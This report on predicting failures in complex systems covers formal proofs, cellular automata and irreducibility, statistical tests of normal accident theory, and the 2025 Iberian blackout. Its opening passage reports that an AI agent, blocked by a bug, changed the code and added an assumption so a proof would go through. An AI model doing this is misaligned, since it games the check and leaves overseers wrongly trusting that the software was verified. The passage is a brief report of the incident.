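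A proof can also be correct but nearly worthless. Late in the project, an agent told the researchers that their theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous because it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, so there was nothing to recover. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. At another point, an agent couldn't complete a proof because of a bug it hadn't spotted, so it changed the code and added an assumption to get around the problem.

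A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to read all 1.6 million lines, but a person must still judge whether the theorem means what it should. For the main result, this involves about 4,600 lines of definitions, on top of a hardware model of about 21,000 lines. That is far less work than examining 10³⁰ states, but it still requires a claim of completeness, about assumptions instead of scenarios. The theorem also doesn't establish that the system will ever respond, or that one program cannot obtain another's secret data.

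Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, found that stating what software should do is now a major obstacle. They gave 500 real programming problems to the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every test were still wrong for some input. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the share of problems the model solved rose from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behavior.

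A model of a power plant would also have to include people. A correct proof about the valves and pumps at Three Mile Island would not have covered the accident unless it included the operators' decision to cut injection, as Michelson's analysis did.

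## Do complex systems set a limit in principle on predicting failure?

Model checkers and proofs are useful because they show what a design will do before anyone runs the real system. Some theorists hold that certain systems allow no such shortcut, even for someone who knows all their rules. If so, some failures might be impossible to foresee, however careful the managers or fast the computers. Much of the evidence comes from cellular automata, which are simple enough to work out by hand.

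### Simple rules with complicated results

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change together in steps, following a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row and each is either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number.

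| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under some rules, the pattern quickly stops changing or starts to repeat. Under rule 128, for instance, every stretch of 1s with a 0 at each end shrinks until it disappears. Rules 30 and 146 produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 produces small structures that travel along the row and collide.

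The Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid. It is not obvious from the rule whether the population will grow forever, but people ran the pattern and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

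In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau used examples like this to define weak emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. People also use "emergent" more loosely for unexpected abilities of language models. Bedau's 2003 restatement of the definition kept the same central condition. He means it to hold regardless of what anyone knows. Even a being that could calculate enormously fast would have to simulate the system, though it would finish sooner. But his evidence about the R pentomino shows only that nobody has found a shortcut.

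Bedau also says that weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle, because anyone who knows the rules and the conditions can simulate the system in advance. A weakly emergent failure is therefore not unforeseeable in Downer's strong sense, "in principle as well as in practice". An argument that some failures are unforeseeable in that sense must rely on more than weak emergence.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

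Wolfram calls the lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility. In 2002 he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes as much computation as the system itself performs. He conjectured that most automata with complicated behavior are irreducible, and that irreducible systems are common in nature. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) objects that Wolfram never says precisely how to count computational steps and gives no formal proof.

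Even rule 30 has been hard to settle. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, posed three problems about the center cell's values when the row starts with a single 1: whether the sequence ever begins to repeat, how often each value occurs, and how much work it takes to compute a distant value. An answer to the third would come close to proving or refuting irreducibility in one case. In September 2026, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) left all three unanswered, and *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) still treated the question about repetition as open.

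By contrast, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s proved that no program can correctly report, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a reporting program existed, someone could write a second program that obtains the report on its own behavior and does the opposite. It would run forever if the report is "stops" and stop if the report is "runs forever", so the report would be wrong either way.

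Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can always tell which ones have it. A similar argument applies to hazards. If a program never touches a certain valve and we add a final instruction to open it, the new program will open the valve if and only if the old one would have stopped. A method that could always tell whether a program will ever open the valve would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

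These theorems also apply to some cellular automata. Conway, who invented the Game of Life, proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable arrangement of gliders. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is also universal. Bedau notes that, as a result, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern in Life whether it will ever stabilize.

But universality doesn't make every computation irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of a program that counts dividing bacteria by adding them one at a time. After 30 generations it has done about a billion additions, but anyone can get the same answer by doubling 30 times. A universal system can run this program, and an observer can still predict the result with very little work.

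### The strongest argument for unforeseeable failure

These results support an argument that is stronger than Perrow's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on anyone being confused. Even if engineers understand every part of a system perfectly, no general procedure can tell them, for every design whose software can carry out any computation, whether it will ever reach a hazard. If their own design is also irreducible, they have to simulate it. But each simulation covers only one set of starting conditions and one series of outside events, and there are usually far too many of these to try.

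A long enough simulation will reveal a failure that occurs after a million steps, but a million steps without a failure don't rule one out on the next step. A safety case needs to establish that a failure won't happen, which an unfinished simulation cannot do. People could stop simulating the R pentomino because they reasoned that the remaining patterns would never grow again, but for some systems nobody may find such reasoning.

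Simple parts also don't guarantee that a system is predictable. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) alternated three trivial rules from cell to cell along a row and found that they could reproduce rule 110. More than 90% of random starting rows settled into this behavior. An inspector who studied each rule separately would have found nothing complicated.

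The argument from undecidability has two weak points. First, the undecidability theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A real controller has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, so a model checker could in principle visit all of them. The number of states prevents this in practice, but that is a weaker limit than impossibility in principle. Second, the theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. Engineers need only a method that works for their own program, and they can often choose a design that is easy to analyze.

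Irreducibility also prevents a computer from skipping steps, but the computer may still work through them faster than the real process does. It may simulate an hour of a slow chemical process in a few seconds, which would give plenty of warning.

### Grouping the cells

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld questioned whether anyone needs to predict every cell. They pointed out that the case for unpredictability assumes infinite precision, whereas people usually want a less detailed answer. For example, physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

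Coarse-graining means describing a system by grouped, less detailed variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of equal size and replaced each block with a single cell, discarding some of the detail. They then looked for a rule that would correctly predict the coarser row. A rule counted as correct only if, for every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then grouping the cells gave exactly the same result as grouping first and then running the coarse rule.

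Rule 146 shows how this works. Divide the row into blocks of three, and count a block as 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. The table shows that a cell becomes 1 under rule 146 only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. So three neighboring 1s can arise only from five cells in which every overlapping trio is on that list:

- If the leftmost trio is 001, the next one begins with 01, and nothing on the list does.
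- If the leftmost trio is 100, the next one has to be 001, and the one after that begins with 01.
- If the leftmost trio is 111, the next one begins with 11 and so has to be 111 too, as does the last.

Three consecutive 1s therefore require five in the row above. Likewise, five require seven, and seven require nine. So after three steps, a block is all 1s exactly when it and both its neighbors were all 1s at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

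Rule 128 is easy to predict. A stretch of ten full blocks loses one at each end every three steps, so it disappears after 15 steps. A full block can never form where there wasn't one before. If three neighboring 1s were a hazard, an analyst who saw none in the starting row would know that the hazard would never occur, even though the rest of the pattern looks random.

The drawback is that seven of the eight possible blocks now look the same. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), the fuller account of their work, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one of these seven blocks with another and ran rule 146 again. The difference spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the coarse pattern didn't change.

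They found valid coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The number overstates the result, because many of those 240 rules were simple to begin with. Some of the complicated ones, such as rules 18, 54 and 126, reduced to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 immediately. One coarse version of rule 110 kept 63 of the 64 possible blocks of six cells distinct, so it hardly simplified anything. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) exaggerates in reporting that rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system", because the simple version captures almost none of what the rule does.

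What it does capture could still be very valuable for safety. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. Any five neighboring cells depend on seven cells in the previous row, so checking the 128 possible combinations of those seven is enough to prove this. If 01010 were the hazard, those checks would rule it out at every step after the starting row, whatever that row contained, even though no general method can predict everything that rule 110 will do. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this kind of prediction trivial, which is fair if the aim is to understand the rule, but it is enough for an analyst who only has to exclude one bad state.

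This works only because 01010 happens to be impossible. Rule 110 can produce many other patterns, and according to the theorems, no general method can decide whether every possible start will lead to a given kind of long-term behavior. Engineers are in a better position than people who study automata, because they can change the rules until a dangerous state becomes impossible.

### The rules that resisted

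Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain the other 16 rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents with left and right, or 0 and 1, exchanged. They suspected the obstacle was limited computing power rather than something deeper, but didn't know. In random samples of automata with more possible values per cell, the share with at least one impossible pattern approached 100% as the blocks grew. This suggests that almost every automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale, although that description might be as uninformative as rule 0.

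Later work has not settled the matter. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for coarse versions among the 256 rules, using every block size up to seven cells. Their program abandoned unpromising choices early instead of trying every grouping. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. No known method can prove that larger blocks would also fail.

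Failure to find a grouping for these 16 rules doesn't prove that they are unpredictable. One of them, rule 154, belongs to Wolfram's class of simple, repetitive rules. People can also make some firm predictions about rule 30. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) reports that if each cell in the starting row has an equal chance of being 0 or 1, so does every later cell. This is because changing the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always changes that later cell, so exactly half of the possible starts make it 1. The result gives the odds for any later cell without a simulation, but it doesn't predict the cell's actual value.

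### How precise must a prediction be?

Tabatabaei Ghomi turns this kind of example into a general argument. He examines several precise definitions of irreducibility and finds that each rules out prediction only by some extreme standard. The halting problem rules out a single method that works for every case, but many methods might each handle a large share of cases. Definitions based on how fast the work grows guarantee that the best method beats the others only for predictions very far ahead. Even where an exact answer would take far too long, as when planning the shortest route through 100 towns, people often find a good approximate one quickly.

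Scientific predictions never meet these extreme standards, because measurements contain errors, many laws give only probabilities, and every model has a limited scope. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility cannot make a phenomenon unpredictable in the ordinary sense. If Bedau requires complete accuracy, every physical system counts as emergent, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. If he accepts less, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is necessary.

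This is a convincing reply to anyone who infers from irreducibility alone that accidents are unforeseeable, but it doesn't show that a useful approximate prediction exists in any particular case. Somebody still has to find one and show that it is reliable, and that search can fail, as it did for the 16 remaining rules.

The philosopher Philippe Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, offers the best defense of the idea that some systems have no shortcut for predicting their behavior. He relies on a result by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about groups of small machines. At every step, all the machines receive the same input, which depends on how many of them are in each state. If the rule for choosing the input treats all states alike, there is a fast way to predict the group's future. If the rule singles out particular states, prediction is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as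 hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution.

Huneman argues that the difference between the two kinds of rule is a mathematical fact that no one could ever remove, however clever. The difference is also not trivial, because some systems are predictable. This answers part of Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection. Exact prediction is a sensible standard within a mathematical model, which has no measurement error, and some systems are much easier to predict exactly than others.

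But this result is less worrying for a hazard analyst than it might seem, because it concerns the exact state and covers a whole family of problems, some of which may be easy. Simulating a few thousand steps of such a group is also quick, so a shortcut matters only for predicting the state an enormous number of steps ahead.

The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed in 2008 that emergence comes in degrees, according to how much simulation someone needs to derive a fact. He acknowledged that the amount might depend on the formal language and on how people count steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers this a serious defect, because the degree of emergence would then depend partly on an arbitrary choice. For practical purposes it may be an advantage, because an analyst wants to know how much work a prediction will take with the tools available, and better tools can make an unforeseeable failure foreseeable.

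### What a hazard analyst needs to predict

A hazard analyst rarely needs to predict the exact future. An analyst can foresee that a reactor core could lose its cooling just by knowing that water can leave faster than the pumps replace it, without following each bubble of steam or listing every reason a valve might stick. Irreducibility mainly makes it hard to predict complete scenarios, rather than to make coarse predictions about hazards like this one.

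Not every coarse prediction is good enough, though. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting, to illustrate that prediction comes in degrees. In his version, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. If a plant had one accident in 10,000 days, a forecaster who announced every day, with complete certainty, that there would be no accident would score 0.0002. That score is nearly perfect, but the forecasts are useless. A good average score is therefore little evidence that a forecaster can predict the rare events that matter for safety.

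A coarse description can also hide the detail that causes an accident. Under Israeli and Goldenfeld's test, the description has left out something essential if two detailed states that look the same in it later diverge in a way that matters.

Once the water in the Three Mile Island reactor began to boil, the same high reading on the pressurizer gauge could mean that the system was nearly full or that the core was losing its water. These two conditions led to very different outcomes.

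People can check a grouping in an automaton against every combination of cells, but engineers can seldom check a summary of a plant so completely. They usually know only that the summary has worked under familiar conditions. An analyst who leaves out detail therefore needs a reason to think it will stay irrelevant during a failure, when temperatures, flows and people's actions may all be abnormal.

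Irreducibility does not affect whether a model is accurate. The rule of the Game of Life fully describes the system, so a simulation of it leaves nothing out, but a model of a plant can omit a faulty valve or a decision that the operators will make. If the model is wrong, a shortcut for computing its result would only give the wrong answer sooner. For example, one bug in the xv6 kernel did not show up in an emulator, and running the emulator for more steps would not have revealed it.

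## Do accident records bear the theory out?

Models can show whether a design allows a dangerous combination of failures, but only accident records show how often such combinations do harm. If Perrow is right, plants that are more complex and more tightly coupled should have more system accidents than simpler plants doing similar work. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported that there had been "very few tests" of the theory since Perrow's book came out in 1984.

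### Comparing industries

Leveson and colleagues made the easiest check, comparing the safety of whole industries with their places on Perrow's chart, and found a poor match. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the complex, tightly coupled corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining is relatively low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. They also count oil refineries and chemical plants, which have high accident rates, as manufacturing, which Perrow placed low. That last example is doubtful, because Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, lists refineries and chemical plants among the complex industrial systems that the theory addresses.

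Accident rates aren't a fair test of the theory, though, because Perrow's claim is about system accidents and an industry's rate counts every kind. A roof fall that kills a miner, for example, usually involves no mysterious interaction. People also take more precautions in industries that could do more harm. Complexity could therefore be making nuclear weapons more dangerous than they need to be while their overall accident rate stays very low.

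Leveson and colleagues would rather classify systems by their actual designs than by industry. Perrow classified space missions as tightly coupled, for example, but they say spacecraft designs are conservative and loosely coupled. They suspect he generalized about nuclear power from the United States, which had historically mandated one basic design.

### Seventy refineries

Frederick Wolf compared plants within one industry, where the hazards are much more alike. Sammarco describes the method Wolf used in his 2000 doctoral dissertation. Wolf modeled a refinery as processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes and units connect and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the number of each, along with knowledge of how refining works, to calculate an index of complexity, which represented the largest number of states the refinery could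 be in.

The index is more precise than anything in Perrow's book, but it measures something slightly different. Perrow defined interactive complexity partly by what operators can see and understand. A row of 20 valves, each open or shut, has about a million possible states even if everyone on the site understands it perfectly.

Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

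In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases (p = .01). He suggested that managers' budget decisions, and not only the requirements of the process, may make a plant tightly coupled. A refinery that is short of money may, for instance, keep fewer spare parts and staff, which leaves it less slack.

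A p-value of .01 means that if resources and releases were unrelated, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong in about 1 of 100 such studies. It does not measure how much resources matter. If the test had been a simple correlation across 70 plants, that p-value would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variation in releases. That would be worth knowing, but would leave most of the differences between refineries unexplained.

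A companion study, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, makes Wolf's interpretation harder to accept. It also covers 70 refineries over the same five years, and it reports the same relationship between resources and releases, also at p = .01, after controlling for complexity and coupling. If those controls worked, resources affected releases by some route other than the coupling the researchers measured. For example, poor maintenance or tired staff could cause leaks in a plant of any design.

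The companion study also found a significant relationship between resources and workers' injury rates, but refineries' capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with either releases or injuries. The spending may still have helped. Managers may spend most after a bad year, which would hide the benefit, and 70 plants may be too few to detect a modest effect.

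### What a higher accident rate can show

Complex refineries could have more accidents simply because they tend to have more parts. If each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, a refinery with 500 valves will average one leak every two years and one with 2,000 will average two a year, even if the valves don't interact. A convincing test has to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of size, age and how conscientiously each plant reports its leaks.

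The choice of releases and fires as the outcome is a bigger problem, because they include component failures, which Perrow considered preventable and vastly more common than system accidents. Suppose that an average refinery has ten releases a year and that one in 100 is a system accident. If greater complexity doubled the number of system accidents, the yearly total would rise only from 10 to 10.1, which is too small a change to detect among 70 plants. On these figures, any difference large enough to detect would come almost entirely from component failures.

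Complexity may still have contributed to those ordinary failures. Leveson and colleagues, who reject much of the theory, accept that complex designs are harder to test thoroughly and so more likely to contain undetected mistakes, though this is a much weaker claim than Perrow's.

Perrow also expects complexity and tight coupling to be especially dangerous together, since a confusing failure is worse when there is no time to work it out. Suppose that simple, loosely coupled refineries have two accidents a decade, that complexity alone raises this to three, and that tight coupling alone raises it to four. Refineries with both properties would then have five accidents if the two effects add, or six if they multiply. The theory would be supported only by a figure clearly above both. Finding that refineries with both properties have the most accidents isn't enough to establish the interaction,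 because that would be true in all of these cases.

Even a strong statistical interaction between complexity and coupling wouldn't show that nobody could have foreseen the accidents. Hopkins, who disputed Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island, also studied the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. Chemical companies commonly use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team works through a plant imagining everything that might go wrong. According to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a commentary on Hopkins's work, investigators found that Longford's managers had done this for some risks but not for others, even in areas where the parent company, Exxon, was already doing such analysis. A statistical study would count an explosion at a complex, tightly coupled gas plant in the theory's favor, but the investigators' finding suggests that the search for hazards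 at Longford was incomplete.

### Do people find complex systems harder to predict?

Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system hard for its operators to understand. He had 32 volunteers from the institute operate a simulated controller for office lights. Each person did three sets of tasks on a more complex version and on a simpler one, in one of two orders, and rated the system after each set. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment took notes, which also counted toward the scores.

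On a scale from 1 to 5, median predictability scores were 2.4 to 2.6 for the complex version and 4.4 to 5.0 for the simple one. People also found the complex version harder to observe and to use, though by smaller margins. Sammarco took 15 possible measures of complexity from a diagram of how the controller's variables depended on one another. Five of them, including the number of independent paths through the diagram, rose as the scores fell.

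He discarded the results of four people who had given almost everything top marks, which did not match the observers' notes. This may have widened the gap a little, but it can hardly explain a difference of about two points.

The experiment is decent evidence that complexity of this kind makes a system feel unpredictable. It doesn't show whether people predicted the system less well, because Sammarco collected opinions and not forecasts. How predictable a system feels can differ greatly from how well people predict it. At Three Mile Island, the operators trusted the pressurizer gauge because they mistakenly thought they knew what it meant.

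### Hopkins's objections

Two years before his article on Three Mile Island, Hopkins (1999) argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts, seems to be wrong in some crucial respects, and has little relevance to policy. He also objected to attempts to extend it with ideas about power and interest groups, because he thought they replaced the theory instead of expanding it. Hopkins (2014) went further in *Issues in safety science*, concluding that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

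Perrow largely conceded that few accidents fit his theory when he excluded Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl. A theory of rare accidents could still be important if those accidents were terrible enough, but researchers will have very few cases to test it on.

The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow doesn't separate the kinds of complexity (structural and dynamic, for example) and coupling (such as through timing or through shared data) that engineers distinguish. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a precise measure, as Wolf and Sammarco both did. But Wolf counted the states of a refinery, while Sammarco counted paths and connections in a diagram, which he thought captured three of Perrow's 13 attributes of complex systems. Because they measured different quantities, one result does little to confirm the other.

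Wolf's work on budgets also illustrates the objection about replacing the theory. If refineries leak because managers have cut costs, the same explanation would apply equally well to a simple plant.

Hopkins is less persuasive about policy. Leveson and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control, one of Perrow's own examples of successful redesign, to deliberately loose coupling. Its designers kept aircraft apart and divided the airspace into sectors with few, carefully controlled handoffs. An engineer could learn from Perrow here without accepting that accidents are inevitable. Accident investigators have found less use for his theory. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* leaves it out of the main discussion because nobody has turned it into a technique for analyzing incidents, though the review credits Perrow's work with shaping how many people think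 about complexity.

And Hopkins's verdict of 2014 is too strong, since Perrow's account does help to explain the slow diagnosis at Three Mile Island.

### Could any record refute it?

Perrow's main opponents study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures, and attribute that record to the organizations' practices. Each side can explain almost any accident record. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash vindicates Perrow or the long decline in crashes vindicates his opponents. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons, but readers can disagree about whether luck or the safeguards prevented disaster.

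Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons for thinking that no evidence could refute Perrow. One is that a safe past never rules out a normal accident in the future. The other is that whether an accident counts as normal can depend on where people draw the system's boundary. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, was unanticipated if the system was the plant and its crew, but not if it included the manufacturer and the regulator, because both had Michelson's report.

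Perrow admitted that his chart might be circular, and his opponents' theory of high-reliability organizations has a similar problem. Hopkins argues that nobody can identify real examples of these organizations on which to test the theory. If an organization qualifies because of its safety record, a serious accident can always disqualify it, so by definition no high-reliability organization ever has one.

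No finite record could contradict the claim that an accident will happen eventually, but some versions of the theory can be tested. Wolf's comparison found more releases at the more complex, tightly coupled refineries, and finding fewer would have been evidence against Perrow. Tested this way, the theory is only a claim about relative accident rates, not about whether accidents are inevitable or can be foreseen.

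Researchers could also test foresight, though it would take more work. They would score each plant's design for complexity and coupling before looking at its accidents. People who hadn't seen the scores would then read the accident reports alongside earlier hazard analyses and memos, and judge whether anyone had described the sequence of events in advance. Perrow would expect the complex, tightly coupled plants to have more accidents that nobody had described. To test the rival theory, researchers would have to choose organizations by their practices rather than their safety records, and then track their accidents from that point on.

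Haavik (2021) writes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the argument has changed very little over the decades. Haavik also reports, without endorsing it, the complaint that people cite Perrow mainly to show that they know the literature.

Silvast and Kelman think engineers should keep learning the theory even if it is a truism, because societies build dangerous systems as though it were false. This is a reasonable argument for being humble about safety cases.

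## What did the 2025 Iberian blackout and AWS outage show?

Two large failures in 2025 left public records detailed enough to compare what happened with what people had known beforehand. On April 28, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. On October 19 and 20, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage of more than 14 hours at its data centers in Northern Virginia. Perrow's theory suggests asking, for each failure, whether people knew of the hazard, whether anyone knew the scenario, whether a safety device was involved, and whether there was time to intervene.

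### Why the voltage rose

Spain's grid failed because its voltage was too high, and grid voltage depends on reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes reactive power as energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. By convention, coils and motors absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs more than it produces when it carries a heavy current, and may produce more than it absorbs when the current is light, so taking load off a line tends to raise the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

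Conventional power stations can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, but Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When one of these plants cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. On the day of the blackout, wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, mostly from the southwest, where few conventional stations were running.

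### From oscillation to collapse

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. Power flows on the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. they swung about 0.63 times a second, an oscillation Bialek attributes to the controls of a single plant. From 12:19 to 12:22 they swung about once every five seconds, a familiar pattern in which generators in Spain and Portugal speed up and slow down against those in Eastern Europe.

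Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, followed a procedure agreed with their French counterparts. They reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France, and disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but each measure also raised the voltage. The first two reduced the load on lines already in service, and the third left less capacity to absorb reactive power. The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the rise as a natural result of the measures and adds that the voltage was still within its operating range.

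The collapse itself took less than 90 seconds. The briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the timing, with power in megawatts (MW):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
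| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW cut removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at other plants, where protective relays disconnected equipment to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further.

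Disconnecting customers is a standard way to stabilize a grid that has lost generation. But customers also absorb reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less current. In the slides for a talk, *Iberian blackout* (2026), Bialek explains that this raised the voltage again and disconnected more plants. The panel found that the automatic systems had worked as designed. But they were designed mainly for falling frequency and were not equipped to stop a fast cascade caused by high voltage.

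The operators still had coils that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected, and somebody had to decide to connect the rest and then switch them by hand. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

### What people knew beforehand

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the blackout was the first on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose. Bialek adds that researchers had paid much more attention to low voltage than to high. The official scale for classifying grid incidents also did not account for such a fast event. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, but the panel's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026) notes that Spanish voltage was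 more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds.

But Red Eléctrica already knew that high voltage could disconnect power plants. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, cites charts that a Red Eléctrica engineer presented in 2023, showing how many hours voltage had been too high and how many plants overvoltage protection had disconnected. On April 22, six days before the blackout, voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts (kV) in less than two minutes. It passed 440 kV in places on a 400 kV grid, and protective devices disconnected some companies from the grid. These details come from EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), paid for by two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa. The companies had an interest in blaming the grid operator, but EPRI took its account of April 22 from the official reports.

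Another warning came shortly after 11 a.m. on the day of the blackout, when railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza disconnected as the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica later called this "a prelude of what could have happened later" elsewhere.

Perrow would ask how many similar warnings had come to nothing. Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout* lists some that had, the voltage fluctuations on January 31 and March 19 that the Spanish government described in its report. People may have learned from them that the grid could survive such swings. But these events all pointed to the same hazard, unlike the thousands of unrelated event reports from American nuclear plants.

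The scenario is harder to judge. Bialek writes of an "unexpected interaction" between oscillations and voltage, but he says in his slides that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected". The two statements are compatible. Engineers knew that the measures against oscillation would raise the voltage, but they had apparently not worked out that plants would start disconnecting while the grid's voltage still looked acceptable.

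When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below Spain's limit of 435 kV and even the 420 kV limit in most of Europe. EPRI thinks the voltage had probably risen too fast for the transformer to adjust, leaving it too high on the side where the plants were. The grid's voltage, like the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island, was a useful summary that became misleading in an unusual state.

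Albustami and Taha have since developed a way to calculate the voltage at each protective relay instead of relying on the grid's voltage. In tests on several simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection before slower controls could respond. This is good evidence that engineers can compute such scenarios if they have the relay settings and a good model, but weaker evidence that anyone would have run the right calculation in April 2025, since Albustami and Taha already knew what to look for. Operators also had little information about small solar installations, and investigators still can't explain many of the disconnections.

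### Complexity or poor rules?

Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the Iberian blackout on a series of circumstances that together went far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. This defense is weak because the losses were not independent. The same rise in voltage pushed many plants toward their limits at once, so the later disconnections were closer to a common-cause failure than to a coincidence.

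Many of the contributing problems also had ordinary remedies. One of the conventional plants that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to control voltage became unavailable the day before the blackout, and the company didn't replace it in time. According to Balkan Green Energy News, a Spanish government committee found that fewer such plants were running than on any earlier day that year. Some of those running absorbed less reactive power than instructed, and a few produced it instead. The rules set no financial penalty for either failure.

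Spain's rules also left almost no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The grid could reach 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some owners had set their relays to disconnect at lower voltages, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies.

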